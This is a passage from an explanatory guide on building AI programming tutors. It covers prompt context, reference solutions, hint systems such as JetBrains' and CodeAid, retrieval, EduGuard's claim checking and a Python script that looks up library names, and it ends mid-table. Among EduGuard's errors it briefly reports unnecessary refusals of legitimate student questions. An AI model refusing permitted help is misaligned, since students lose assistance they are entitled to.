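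Adding a reason helped gpt-oss-120b and hurt Claude Sonnet 5, so a developer who changes models should retest the wording. Tsuchida and colleagues found the missing comments by checking the line below each function's first line. A project could run the same check before accepting an agent's changes, which is more dependable than prompt wording for a rule this mechanical.

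## Giving the model the student's code, the exercise and the limits of the course

To follow a rule in the system prompt, a model needs facts that the rule does not supply. A developer can put many of these facts in the prompt too. For the `average_positive` exercise, they could include the exercise text, the student's function, any error message, the test results, a list of topics taught so far and the instructor's reference solution.

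### What each item helps prevent

| Item in the prompt | Bad advice it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise text | "Your function is correct", from a model that doesn't know the task | The text may leave out something the teacher expects |
| Student's current code | A warning about a common mistake that this student did not make | The model can misread the code |
| Error message | A wrong guess about what stopped the program | Many faults, including the one in `average_positive`, produce no message |
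| Test results | "Your function returns 3 for `[2, 4, -6]`" | A failed test shows that the output is wrong, but not why |
| Taught topics | A list comprehension in a course that has not covered them | The model can ignore the list |
| Reference solution | A mistaken idea of what a correct program does | The model can repeat the solution or push the student towards it |

The exercise text matters most when a program runs without crashing. In `average_positive`, only the function's name shows that dividing by the length of the whole list is a mistake.

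A model can often give useful debugging help without seeing the error message. *Debugging Without Error Messages* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on faulty programs with the messages left out. Raters found 70.8% of its replies useful, but only 45.0% explained and fixed the error perfectly. Showing the model an example of a good reply, or fine-tuning it on such replies, made no significant difference to quality.

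A model given test results and program output doesn't have to predict what the code does. The hint system in *Closing the Loop* (2025) runs the student's program and passes its output to GPT-4o before requesting a debugging hint. A model given that output has less reason to guess that `average_positive([2, 4, -6])` returns 3.

The list of topics has to match the course, because courses differ in whether they teach features such as list comprehensions. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) compared students at Wellesley College, which teaches list comprehensions, with students at Oberlin College, which does not. When shown model-written code that used list comprehensions, 20 of 33 Wellesley students and 9 of 24 Oberlin students said it resembled code they would write themselves.

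### The pull of a reference solution

A reference solution gives the model a correct answer to compare with the student's work. The clearest measurements of its effect come from physics, where *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested five models as graders. Adding the official solution to the prompt cut GPT-5.2's average error from 13.1% to 8.3% of the marks, and the other four models also improved.

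In the same experiment, every model graded worse when given a deliberately false solution than when given none. Some correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from the false reference. An instructor's program is usually right, but a correct student program can look quite different from it. For `average_positive`, a student might copy the positive numbers into a new list and divide their sum by its length. If the reference solution uses a counter instead, a model that relies on it too heavily could report the missing counter as a fault.

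A model given the reference solution can also repeat it in its feedback, which led Hellas and colleagues to take the solution out of their prompt. Other developers keep it and restrict what the model may write. The prompt in *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (2024) contains the exercise, a model solution and the student's program, and tells the model not to include code in the feedback. The prompts in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) also include a sample solution and a rule against revealing it. Students in that course solved the assignments at very similar rates whichever type of feedback they received, including compiler errors alone.

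Tutors steer students towards particular approaches even without a reference solution. In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) simulated conversations about 150 interview-style programming problems, each with three correct solutions of different efficiency. If the tutor opened by suggesting one approach, the simulated student proposed another valid one. A model judged whether the tutor's next reply supported the student's approach, counting general advice that suited any approach as support. Even by this generous standard, the four models tested supported the student's approach in only 28% to 59% of conversations, depending on the model, the opening and whether the student's reasoning was sound.

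In one conversation, the task was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The student suggested comparing each number with the later ones, which works. Llama 3.3 70B replied that this would be inefficient and asked how to store earlier numbers for quick lookup. The criticism was accurate, but it diverted the student from finishing a correct program.

Opening with "What's your current approach to the problem?" was a simple remedy. When the student's reasoning was sound, it raised support from 34% to 53% for GPT-OSS 120B, with smaller gains for Qwen and Gemma and none for Llama.

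Listing several solutions in the prompt helped a fine-tuned tutor mainly after the student had finished. Cen and Sonkar fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on conversations in which the tutor built on the student's approach. The model supported students with sound reasoning in 61% of conversations without the list and 57% with it, and students with flawed reasoning in 60% and 62%. After students with sound reasoning had finished, the list raised the tutor's score from 0.57 to 0.94 on a scale from −1 (always moving to a less efficient approach) to 1 (always moving to a more efficient one). Cen and Sonkar did not test the list on a model without this training, so it may work differently in an ordinary tutor.

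### How the JetBrains system builds a hint

A developer can also use parts of the reference solution without showing the model all of it. *One Step at a Time* (Birillo, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes a hint system that does this for beginners' Kotlin projects in JetBrains Academy, which teaches programming inside the company's professional code editors. When a student is stuck and presses "Get Hint", GPT-4 produces the hint in three stages.

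In the first stage, the model divides the task into subgoals, which are small steps towards a working program. Its prompt has six inputs:

- the task description;
- the signatures of functions the student may need to write, meaning their names, parameters and return types, which software extracts from the reference solution;
- functions that the student already wrote for earlier tasks in the project;
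- any fixed hints that the course's author prepared for common difficulties;
- the topics introduced in the project, such as variables, loops or functions;
- the exact strings, such as messages to print, that appear in the reference solution.

Birillo and colleagues gave the model the strings and function signatures from the reference solution, but withheld the rest to avoid biasing the model towards the author's approach. They included the strings because GPT models tended to rephrase messages slightly, and the projects often required the exact wording. The signatures should discourage the model from inventing function names that do not fit the project. The prompt also names the programming language to steer the model towards functions built into Kotlin.

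The prompt requires at least six subgoals because the model otherwise wrote steps that were too broad. On easy tasks, this minimum produced filler such as "save the file", so the model labels each step as "code" or "no-code", and software deletes the "no-code" steps.

In the second stage, the model receives the subgoals, the student's code and any errors from a test run, and writes a modified version of the program. After some trimming, this version becomes the code hint. In the third stage, the model compares the student's code with the trimmed version and writes a short instruction, without code, for the next step. The student sees this text hint first, with the relevant line highlighted, and can then ask for the code hint.

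The trimming uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. Software compares the student's program with the reference solution to find the functions that still need work. It discards the model's changes to all other functions, and if several relevant functions have changed, it keeps only the changes to the first. It also automatically fixes 30 common style and quality problems.

Three more rules limit the size of the hint. If the model has written a whole new function, the software keeps the first line and replaces the body with a "TODO" marker. If the model has changed both the condition and the body of an `if` statement, the software keeps only the new condition. If it has made several changes within the body, the software keeps only the first.

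A filter like this would suit `average_positive`. The usual correction creates a counter, increases it for each positive number and divides by it at the end. If the filter kept only the first change, `count = 0`, the text hint could be "Create a variable to count the positive numbers." The student would still have to work out where to increase the counter and what to do with it.

For functions with a body of at most three lines, the system skips the model's version and uses the reference solution. This prevents the model from inventing anything in the code hint, but it gives the student the reference solution to that function verbatim. For longer functions, trimming does not test whether the code works, so a short, tidy hint can still be wrong. A later section covers the separate check of running the code before showing the hint.

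### What experts and students made of the hints

Experienced programmers with teaching experience checked the subgoals and the hints in two rounds each, and Birillo and colleagues revised the system between rounds. The researchers used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for these checks to save money.

| Share that met the criterion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals: describe specific actions | 38% | 75% |
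| Subgoals: contain only coding steps | 52% | 81% |
| Subgoals: contain nothing misleading | 58% | Slightly higher |
| Hints: contain nothing misleading | 27% | Slightly higher |
| Hints: are a suitable next step | 41% | 54% |

Four experts judged the subgoals, for 50 tasks in the first round and 16 in the second. Two experts judged the hints, first for 24 student submissions that had all failed their tests, then for 48 partial solutions that compiled and came from various stages of the work. The two hint samples therefore differed in kind as well as size. With samples this small, the rise from 41% to 54% could easily be due to chance.

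The subgoals clearly became more specific, and 79% of the final hints matched them. The results for misleading information are much less encouraging. The experts found some, such as nonexistent functions, undefined variables and wrong constants, in nearly three quarters of the first hints. An improvement described as "slightly higher" probably still leaves a majority of hints with something misleading. The revisions mainly removed unnecessary changes, oversized steps and stray comments, which static analysis can detect. A false statement about what the next step should be is much harder to detect with static analysis.

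Fourteen students from two universities then used the GPT-4 version for at least five of the six projects in the course. They requested 191 hints, asked to see the code for 101 and accepted 65 code hints. In 47 cases, they requested another hint without accepting the first or changing their program. Eight of the fourteen said they would keep using the system. All of them already knew basic programming concepts, and one completed an entire project using only the hints. The trial did not compare students with and without hints or test what they learned.

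A correct hint can also be too small to help. Birillo, Rostovskii and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Student Interaction with AI-Powered Next-Step Hints*, recorded 34 students who were new to Kotlin. One student received a code hint to declare a variable, `var complete: Boolean`, without a starting value, which Kotlin allows if the program sets the value later. The student left out the type and got compilation errors, then tried `False` before arriving at `false`.

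### Correcting the program before explaining it

The JetBrains system writes the code hint before the text hint but shows the student the text hint first. An earlier version also wrote the text hint first. Birillo and colleagues took the idea of writing the code first from CodeAid, a tutor for C programming, and found that it improved their hints too.

CodeAid's designers first asked the model for a list of suggested fixes. They saw a significant improvement in the quality and accuracy of the suggestions when the model instead wrote a corrected program and then explained the changes (Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues, 2024). The grading prompt in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* similarly tells the model to work out its own solution before judging the student's. Neither team published figures comparing the two approaches, but a plausible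 reason for CodeAid's improvement is that the model can base its explanation on the differences between the student's program and the corrected one.

After a redesign halfway through the course, CodeAid's "Help Fix Code" feature worked in five steps:

1. Software removes the comments from the student's program and standardises its layout.
2. The model writes a corrected version, using the student's description of what the program should do or the error message.
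3. Software matches the lines of the two versions.
4. It marks each line that the model changed, removed or added.
5. The model explains each mark.

The student sees the explanations beside the original code but never sees the corrected program, so the model can work from a complete solution without revealing it. The second step is the weak point, because if the correction is wrong, the explanations will probably be wrong too. If the model rewrites a working `for` loop as a `while` loop, the software will also mark those lines as changed, and the model may explain them as if they contained a fault.

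CodeAid also shows students official documentation for functions relevant to their question. The model lists the function names, and ordinary software retrieves the entries from a local copy of the C standard library documentation. Students can use these entries to check the model's advice.

### A tutor that follows the course

*Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a Python tutor for first-year business students that combines most of these inputs. The tutor's web page contains a code editor and the exercise. It can send the model the exercise text and the current code along with the student's question, depending on a setting that students can change. The model also has the earlier conversation and can search the course's slides, annotated examples, assignments and explanatory texts. Its instructions are to give hints, use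 only concepts from the course and reject questions outside it.

Thirty-nine students, 26 of them with no programming experience, had access to the tutor for four weeks and then answered a survey. On average, they rated it 3.97 for understanding the current state of their code, 3.82 for understanding the exercise and 4.21 for consistency with the course, where higher numbers mean stronger agreement. The highest score in this part of the survey, 4.54, was for the statement that combining the exercise and the code would help in future exercises. One student especially liked that the tutor knew what the course had already covered.

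Groher and colleagues also sorted 304 interactions by what the student wanted. The largest groups were requests to explain a concept (61), requests for an implementation (47) and questions about how to do something (38). But the study included only questions sent with the automatic exercise and code context switched off, so these logs are little help in judging how well the tutor used that context.

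The evidence for the tutor is therefore mostly student opinion. Students gave its answers an average of 4.03 for trust, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct or whether students learned more. There was also no comparison group without context, unlike in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 132 students.

### Misreading code that is in the prompt

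CodeAid provides better evidence on accuracy. About 700 students took the twelve-week C course in which it was available, and 372 of them used it. Two researchers rated 1,749 of its responses and judged 79% technically correct, counting even minor inaccuracies as errors. The rate varied widely between features:

| Feature | What the student supplies | Correct responses | Number rated |
|---|---|---|---|
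| Explain Code | Code, typically starter code from the course | 95% | 95 |
| Help Write Code | A description of what the code should do | 92% | 77 |
| General Question | A question without a separate program | 91% | 733 |
| Question from Code | A program and a question about it | 66% | 467 |
| Help Fix Code | A faulty program and what it should do | 63% | 340 |

The two least accurate features both had the student's program in the prompt. "Explain Code" also received a program and had the highest score, so the code itself was not the obstacle. Explaining starter code from the teaching staff is easier than finding out why a student's program goes wrong, which requires the model to identify what the program does even where it departs from the usual way of writing it.

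Overall correctness rose from 74% to 87% after the redesign, which also brought a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the mix of questions had also changed by then. General questions grew from about a third of all uses to about half, and requests to fix code fell from 27% to 13%. If each feature had stayed at the accuracy shown in the table, this shift alone would have raised the total from about 76% to 82%. Students' average rating of "Help Fix Code" fell from 2.88 to 2.38 out of 5, although their programs had also become more complex. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also collected complaints about "Question from Code", including that CodeAid could not understand the code students gave it.

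GPT-4 Turbo raised irrelevant or imaginary issues even when it had the student's code. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), it reviewed programs that had failed their tests, and more than 45% of its replies mentioned issues unrelated to the failure. Some were matters of taste, such as using a `while` loop where a `for` loop would do. Others were false claims that a program gave the wrong output for a particular input.

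## Retrieving course material and checking claims against it

A semester of slides, lecture transcripts and assignment sheets is usually too much to include in the prompt with every question, so software has to select the relevant parts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the course material for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model's answer can still misrepresent those passages or fail to use them, so some developers also check the answer against the course material before the student sees it.

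### How a question leads to a passage

Suppose a student runs `average_positive([])` and asks, "Why does an empty list give me ZeroDivisionError?" The function divides by the length of the list, which is 0. If the course notes explain this, the tutor has to find the explanation.

Before any student asks a question, the developer splits the course material into chunks. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for introductory programming that uses chunks of 180 to 250 words. The tutor stores code snippets and error messages as separate chunks because their exact wording matters. If a split separates an example from the warning that follows it, the search may return the example alone.

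Keyword search looks for chunks that contain the words in the question. The usual method, BM25, gives rare words more weight, so a match on `ZeroDivisionError` counts for far more than a match on "list". This works well for exception names, function names and assignment numbers, but it helps little when a student writes "it crashes when there's nothing in there".

Vector search handles that wording better. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the question in the same way and returns the chunks with the most similar numbers. This can fail to separate names with related meanings but different effects, so a question about Python's `append` may bring up the notes on `extend`, which also adds to a list.

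EduGuard runs both searches and merges the two rankings by reciprocal-rank fusion. In its usual form, the score of a passage d is

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank(d))

The sum covers every ranking in which the passage appears, and k is a constant, commonly 60. For the question about the empty list, the calculation might look like this:

| Passage | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
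| Notes on averages, with a warning about empty lists | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| List of common exceptions | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311 |
| Slide on empty lists that does not name the exception | not found | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The notes on averages rank first because both searches ranked them fairly high. But the formula uses only each passage's rank in the two searches, not how well it matched. If the course never covered exceptions, some passage still ranks first, and the tutor still receives a full set.

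A relevance filter can remove poor matches, although a strict one also removes useful passages. *BLADE* (Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr, 2026) describes an assistant for a university natural language processing course that retrieves 50 candidates and has a language model filter the best 20. The system prompt tells the answering model to use only the retrieved material and to say when that material is insufficient. Jayaweera and colleagues did not measure the answers' accuracy, so it is unclear how well these instructions worked.

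In the last step, the system puts the best chunks into the prompt (EduGuard uses five) and the model writes an answer. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, found problems before and after this step in CourseChat, a tutor for business students. A follow-up such as "Can you show me that with numbers?" contains no topic to search for. In one course, CourseChat kept to the intended topic in 31 of 60 follow-ups. Adding software that works out the topic from the recent conversation raised this to 60 of 60, with no change to the language model.

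The model could also misstate a passage that the search had correctly found. In one trial, a larger model had to list exact quotations from its sources before answering, and software checked that the quotations were genuine, but not that the answer followed from them. Nine of twelve answers passed, but one of the nine contained a materially wrong claim. In one case, the model turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee.

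### The CS50 assistant at Harvard

CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, was an early and very large user of RAG. In *Teaching CS50 with AI*, Liu, Zenke and colleagues (2024) describe the CS50 Duck, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They gave it to about 70 summer students in 2023, then to thousands of online students, and that autumn to about 500 students on campus. Students could use it on a website, in their code editor or on the course's discussion forum, where it used retrieval to answer questions.

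The team searched only lecture captions, which they cut into 30-second segments, and used only vector search. At an ordinary speaking pace, each segment holds about 75 words, and a two-minute explanation is split across four segments. Captions also omit code that the lecturer shows on screen but doesn't read aloud.

A senior staff member from outside the development team checked the accuracy of all 64 answers that the chatbot posted on the forum that summer. Of the 25 answers about course content, 22 were correct (88%), as were 30 of the 39 about administration (77%). Liu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to changes in the syllabus since GPT-4's training. Retrieval can account for such changes only if the collection includes the current syllabus, and lecture captions are a poor source of this year's deadlines.

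In autumn 2023, staff endorsed 70 of the chatbot's 180 forum answers (39%). This rate is a poor measure of accuracy because an unendorsed answer is not necessarily wrong. The team also suspected that students were bringing harder questions to the forum after failing to get help from the chatbot elsewhere. These figures don't measure what retrieval contributed, because nobody asked GPT-4 the same questions without the captions.

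*Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 211,000 students had sent the chatbot 10 million queries by mid-November 2024. The chatbot still searched lecture captions. In the paper's new evaluation, teaching staff judged which of two replies came from the better tutor, so it measured teaching style more than factual accuracy. The most direct evidence of accuracy in the two papers is still one person's assessment of 64 answers.

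### Function documentation for coding assistants

Studies of coding assistants have compared the same model with and without retrieval, using function documentation instead of lecture notes. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose four less common Python libraries with 1,017 suitable functions in total. Each task gave the model a few lines of code with a function call missing, along with the expected output, and asked it to supply the call. The researchers then ran the code to see whether the output matched.

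Adding the five best-matching documentation entries to the prompt raised average pass rates by 83% to 220%, depending on the library. On Ibis, a data analysis library, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 23% of the tasks without documentation, 67% with five entries and 88% with only the correct entry. Part of the gap between 67% and 88% arose because the search missed the correct entry. In other cases, the search found it but the other entries misled the model. One task in another library needed `starts_with`, but the search also returned `ends_with`, and Qwen used that instead. It solved the task when the prompt contained only the entry for `starts_with`.

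Across the four libraries, the five entries made Qwen fail about 4% of the tasks it could otherwise have solved, far fewer than the 45% they enabled it to solve. But these gains are close to an upper limit, because each entry contained the example from which the researchers built the task. That overlap also favoured keyword search, which put the correct entry in the top five for 72% to 94% of tasks in most conditions and clearly beat both vector methods.

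Chen and colleagues therefore ran another test on 133 functions whose entries contained a different example. The correct entry still raised Qwen 32B's pass rate from 56% to 83%. Deleting the example from the entry helped four of the five models tested, raising the smaller Qwen 7B's pass rate from 66% to 78%. An example that does not fit the task can evidently be worse than no example, although examples that did fit were by far the most useful part of the documentation.

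Models sometimes made things up even with the right documentation in the prompt. One had the entry for `rolling_quantile` and still added an argument, `min_periods=1`, that made the call wrong.

Irrelevant documentation does the most harm when the model could already answer correctly without it. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 622 tasks that required functions from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. It counted a call as valid if it supplied arguments that the target function accepts. GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 93.7% of common functions but only 38.6% of rare ones, which occur at most ten times in a large public collection of code. Documentation raised the figure for rare functions to 47.9%, but with an imperfect search it lowered the figure for common functions by 39 percentage points.

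The researchers also controlled how often the search returned the right entry. When it was right half the time, the small model StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls to common functions fell from 84.4% to 67.3%. Documentation hurt performance on common functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time, but it helped with rare functions even when the search was poor.

This suggests that a tutor for beginners should retrieve documentation selectively. Python's basic functions are among the most common in any training set, so documentation has little to add, and an irrelevant entry could make a good answer worse. Jain and colleagues had the model draft a function call first, and retrieved documentation only if the function's name was missing from an index of real functions or the model's confidence was low. This improved GPT-4o's overall result by 8.2 percentage points.

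Later papers agree that retrieval needs care but differ on how much harm it can do. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that irrelevant context notably lowered performance on questions about whole software projects. In *SWE-QA* (2026), distracting passages lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 by only 0.04 points and that of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by about one point. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) found that retrieval also introduced indentation and type errors that were rare or absent without it, and recommends against always using it.

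### How EduGuard checks an answer

EduGuard adds a check on what the model has written. It handles each question in six steps:

1. It classifies the question, for example as debugging help or an attempt to get a direct answer, and looks for phrases such as "write the full code".
2. It retrieves up to five chunks of course material.
3. It chooses one of five responses: explaining a concept, giving a hint, locating a bug, correcting a misconception, or refusing and offering guidance.
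4. Llama 3.1 8B drafts the answer from the question, the chunks, the chosen response and the instructor's rules on permitted help.
5. It splits the draft into individual claims and checks each one against the course material.
6. It checks the draft for solution leakage, such as complete runnable code where the rules allow only hints.

If the draft passes both checks, the student sees it along with a question that encourages reflection. If not, the model tries once more with feedback from the check. If the second draft also fails, EduGuard declines to answer and offers guidance instead.

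The fifth step relies on an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. EduGuard retrieves three chunks for each claim and has a model called DeBERTa-v3-large-MNLI compare the claim with each of them. The claim counts as supported if at least one chunk implies it with a probability of 0.65 or more. Because the model sees one chunk at a time, a claim that follows only from two chunks together is likely to fail. EduGuard then calculates

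U = unsupported claims / all claims

and rejects the draft if U is greater than 0.20.

Suppose a student asks why `average_positive([2, 4, -6])` returns 2, and the draft makes five claims. The scores here are invented for illustration:

| Claim in the draft | Highest score | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "`len` counts every element of a list." | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| "`n > 0` is false for negative numbers." | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
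| "`total += n` adds `n` to `total`." | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| "An average is a sum divided by a count." | 0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| "Your loop skips the last element." | 0.05 | No | No |

One claim in five is unsupported, so U = 1/5 = 0.20. This is not above the limit, so the student receives the false claim along with the true ones.

Now suppose the draft also contains the sentence "You should divide by the number of positive values." This sentence is true and more useful than anything else in the answer, but it may score only 0.40 unless the notes discuss this exercise. U would then be 2/6, or 0.33, and EduGuard would reject the draft, including its false claim, only because this true sentence also failed the test.

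The rule is also stricter for short answers. It rejects a draft with up to four claims if even one is unsupported, but rejects a draft with five to nine claims only if at least two are.

### EduGuard's results

Two instructors and three teaching assistants wrote 600 test queries. There were 120 concept questions, 120 debugging cases, 120 misconceptions, 120 requests for help with assignments, 60 attempts to extract direct answers and 60 questions mixing Bangla and English. Hossain and colleagues compared EduGuard with six other tutors. The tutor based on GPT-4o mini and the plain Llama tutor had no retrieval but had a strong prompt against giving answers away.

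| Tutor | Correct answers | Hallucinated claims | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 14.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5% | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama with basic RAG | 84.8% | 10.8% | 31.2% |
| RAG with a personalised tutoring prompt | 86.6% | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| RAG with assignment rules | 87.4% | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| RAG with self-check | 88.1% | 7.2% | 17.8% |
| EduGuard | 90.1% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

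Basic RAG made fewer unsupported claims than the plain Llama tutor but leaked more solutions. One reason is that the course material includes lab instructions, and basic RAG used them to assemble nearly complete code when a student asked for the full code of a lab exercise. Basic RAG may also have lacked the plain tutor's prompt against giving answers, so retrieval may not account for the whole increase.

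EduGuard did significantly better on all three measures than the self-check version, in which Llama criticised and revised its own answer, although the gain in correct answers was only two percentage points. The difference in hallucination was clearer, and separate tests suggest that the entailment model was the cause. Hallucination rose from 4.9% to 10.0% without it. When Llama did the checking instead and the rest of the system stayed the same, hallucination was 7.7%, perhaps because a model tends to miss its own mistakes.

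Leakage depended more on other parts of the system. Removing the step that chooses a type of response raised it from 9.8% to 27.0%, and removing the assignment rules raised it to 18.8%.

They also tried different limits for the share of unsupported claims:

| Limit on U | Hallucinated claims | Acceptable answers refused or rewritten | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
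| 0.15 | 4.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| 0.20 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 0.25 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| 0.30 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Tightening the limit from 0.20 to 0.10 removed about one hallucinated claim per hundred claims but nearly doubled the share of acceptable answers that EduGuard held back. The results for 0.20 are identical to the main results, so the researchers apparently used the same queries for both. That could make the chosen setting look slightly better than it would on new questions.

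The closest thing to an independent test used 150 public forum questions about CS50 assignments and topics. EduGuard answered 86.7% correctly, with 6.8% hallucination and 8.9% leakage. The self-check version answered 84.0% correctly, with 9.2% hallucination and 15.7% leakage. With so few questions, the confidence intervals overlap considerably. Every tutor's answers had less support from the course material than before, because the posts often contained incomplete code or referred to files the tutor did not have.

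### What counts as a hallucination in these figures

The 4.9% figure measures agreement with the course material more than truth. A correct statement about Python counts against a tutor if it isn't in the notes. This particularly disadvantages the GPT-4o mini tutor, which never saw the notes. The measure also favours EduGuard, which removes unsupported claims before the measurement.

The published definitions leave some doubt about what the evaluators counted. Under the paper's formulas, every claim is either grounded or hallucinated, so the two percentages should add up to 100. But for the GPT-4o mini tutor, 58.7% of claims are listed as grounded and 14.9% as hallucinated, which leaves more than a quarter in neither group. The accompanying text limits hallucinations to unsupported claims "presented as factual feedback", which may explain the gap, but the paper gives no rule for identifying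 such claims. It reports how well the raters agreed on correctness but not on hallucination.

The share of correct answers is therefore the safer measure, and EduGuard's lead is smaller by that measure. About one answer in ten was still not correct, even though fewer than one claim in twenty counted as hallucinated.

Another limitation is that the team wrote the queries to test what EduGuard controls. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model, and the study does not show how much the check would help a stronger model that already makes fewer mistakes. In a trial, ten students each solved one task with EduGuard and one with the GPT-4o mini tutor. Their average scores afterwards were 81.2% and 74.2%, respectively, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

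### Claims about one particular program

A more basic limitation is that the entailment model checks claims against course notes, which describe Python in general, while students ask about functions they have just written. No passage in the notes implies the true claim "`average_positive([2, 4, -6])` returns 2" or the false claim "Your loop skips the last element". Both should get low scores, so the check cannot tell them apart.

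The check may even pass a draft that repeats the student's mistake. Notes on averages probably explain that `sum(nums) / len(nums)` gives the average of a list. A draft that tells the student "dividing by `len(nums)` gives the average" could score well above 0.65, even though that division is the bug.

Adding the student's function to the searchable material would not solve this. The entailment model only compares two pieces of text, but a function's output depends on what happens when Python runs it, and a tiny change to the text can change the output completely. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) builds test cases for code search by making a single change to a correct Python function, such as swapping an operator or moving a limit by one, so that the function still runs but returns the wrong output. The two versions look almost identical, as would versions of `average_positive` with the right and wrong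 divisors.

Hossain and colleagues encountered this problem when they examined 110 of EduGuard's errors. The most common cause, at 31%, was that the retrieved material lacked the necessary detail. Another 24% involved reasoning about code that would have required tracing or running it, and the researchers recommend adding code execution to check claims about code. Mixed-language questions accounted for 18%, unnecessary refusals for 15%, and hints that were too broad or too narrow for 12%.

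### A second language model as reviewer

Unlike EduGuard's entailment model, a general language model can at least read the student's code alongside the feedback. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested several models as feedback reviewers. Each reviewer received the assignment, the submission and the feedback, and looked for three kinds of hallucination: contradictions of the assignment or submission, contradictions within the feedback, and contradictions of known facts. Human experts labelled 200 pieces of feedback that eight models had written about artificial versions of real computer science assignments and submissions. The researchers then compared the reviewers with the experts on a part of this set held out from training.

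The reviewers did worse than human experts at this task. The best was o3-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 0.430 out of 1 for chance-corrected agreement with the human labels when its prompt included labelled examples. GPT-4.1 with the same kind of prompt scored 0.138. The human coders averaged 0.704, but that figure comes from only 16 pieces of feedback that all three had labelled.

The gap looks much smaller when measured by accuracy, which was 86.0% for o3-pro and 89.7% for the humans. When most feedback contains no hallucination, a reviewer can score high accuracy while missing many of the hallucinations. Even the 0.430 for o3-pro may be too high, because the coders were allowed to consult its labels, and those of the related model o3, while choosing their own labels.

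Training GPT-4.1 on 100 human-labelled examples raised its agreement across all 16 aspects of feedback quality to 0.686, slightly above the human average of 0.655. Its agreement on hallucinations was only 0.362. A developer who looked only at the overall score could overestimate how well the model detects false statements.

Qian and colleagues used this trained reviewer to compare ten models as tutors. It found no hallucination in 99.5% of the feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99.0% of that from GPT-4.1, compared with 80.5% for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The high scores should be treated with caution, since the reviewer may have missed errors and was itself a version of GPT-4.1. Still, the large gap suggests that small models like the one in EduGuard have more to gain from checking. In the proposed system, the tutor would rewrite feedback that the reviewer flagged, but the researchers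 did not test whether the rewritten feedback would be better.

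## Checking library and function names against what exists

Language models often miss false statements when they review feedback, but checking whether a function exists doesn't require one. A short program can test a reply against a "standard library only" rule by looking up each name in an installed copy of Python.

### A standard library rule as a program

The program below takes the Python code from a tutor's reply and returns a list of problems.

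```python
import ast
import importlib
import sys

def check_names(code):
    tree = ast.parse(code)
    problems = []
    modules = {}      # name used in the code -> module it refers to

    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            for item in node.names:
                if item.name.split(".")[0] in sys.stdlib_module_names:
                    modules[item.asname or item.name] = item.name
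                else:
                    problems.append(f"{item.name} is not in the standard library")

    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and isinstance(node.value, ast.Name):
            if node.value.id in modules:
                module = modules[node.value.id]
                if not hasattr(importlib.import_module(module), node.attr):
                    problems.append(f"{module}.{node.attr} does not exist")

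    return problems
```

`ast.parse` turns the code into a tree in which imports, names and function calls are separate parts, without running it. The first loop lists the imports and compares each module with `sys.stdlib_module_names`, a set of standard library module names available since Python 3.10. The set holds only top-level names, so the program looks up `os.path` as `os`. The second loop finds expressions of the form `module.name` and uses `hasattr` to test whether the module contains that name.

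Suppose the tutor suggests this replacement for the student's function:

```python
import statistics

def average_positive(nums):
    return statistics.positive_mean(nums)
```

The import passes because `statistics` is in the set. The last line refers to `statistics.positive_mean`, which the program can't find in the module, so it returns "statistics.positive_mean does not exist". If the code had imported NumPy, the program would have correctly reported that NumPy is not in the standard library, but that is a fault only if the course forbids other packages.

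`hasattr` works on a loaded module, and loading a module runs its code, so the program loads only standard library modules. A developer who extends the program to other packages should not load one just because a model recommended it.

The check also has to run in the student's version of Python. It ignores `from statistics import positive_mean`, which would take a few more lines to handle.

Hints written as sentences are harder to check. "Use `statistics.positive_mean(nums)`" contains no import, so the checker would find no module to look up. Treating every standard library module as already imported could solve this, but it causes false alarms. Beginners often name a list `queue`, which is also the name of a standard module. That module has no `append`, so the checker would reject the valid advice `queue.append(x)`.

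### What a name lookup misses

Some bad advice contains only names that exist, or names that the program cannot connect to a module.

| Advice for `average_positive` | Why the lookup finds no problem | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
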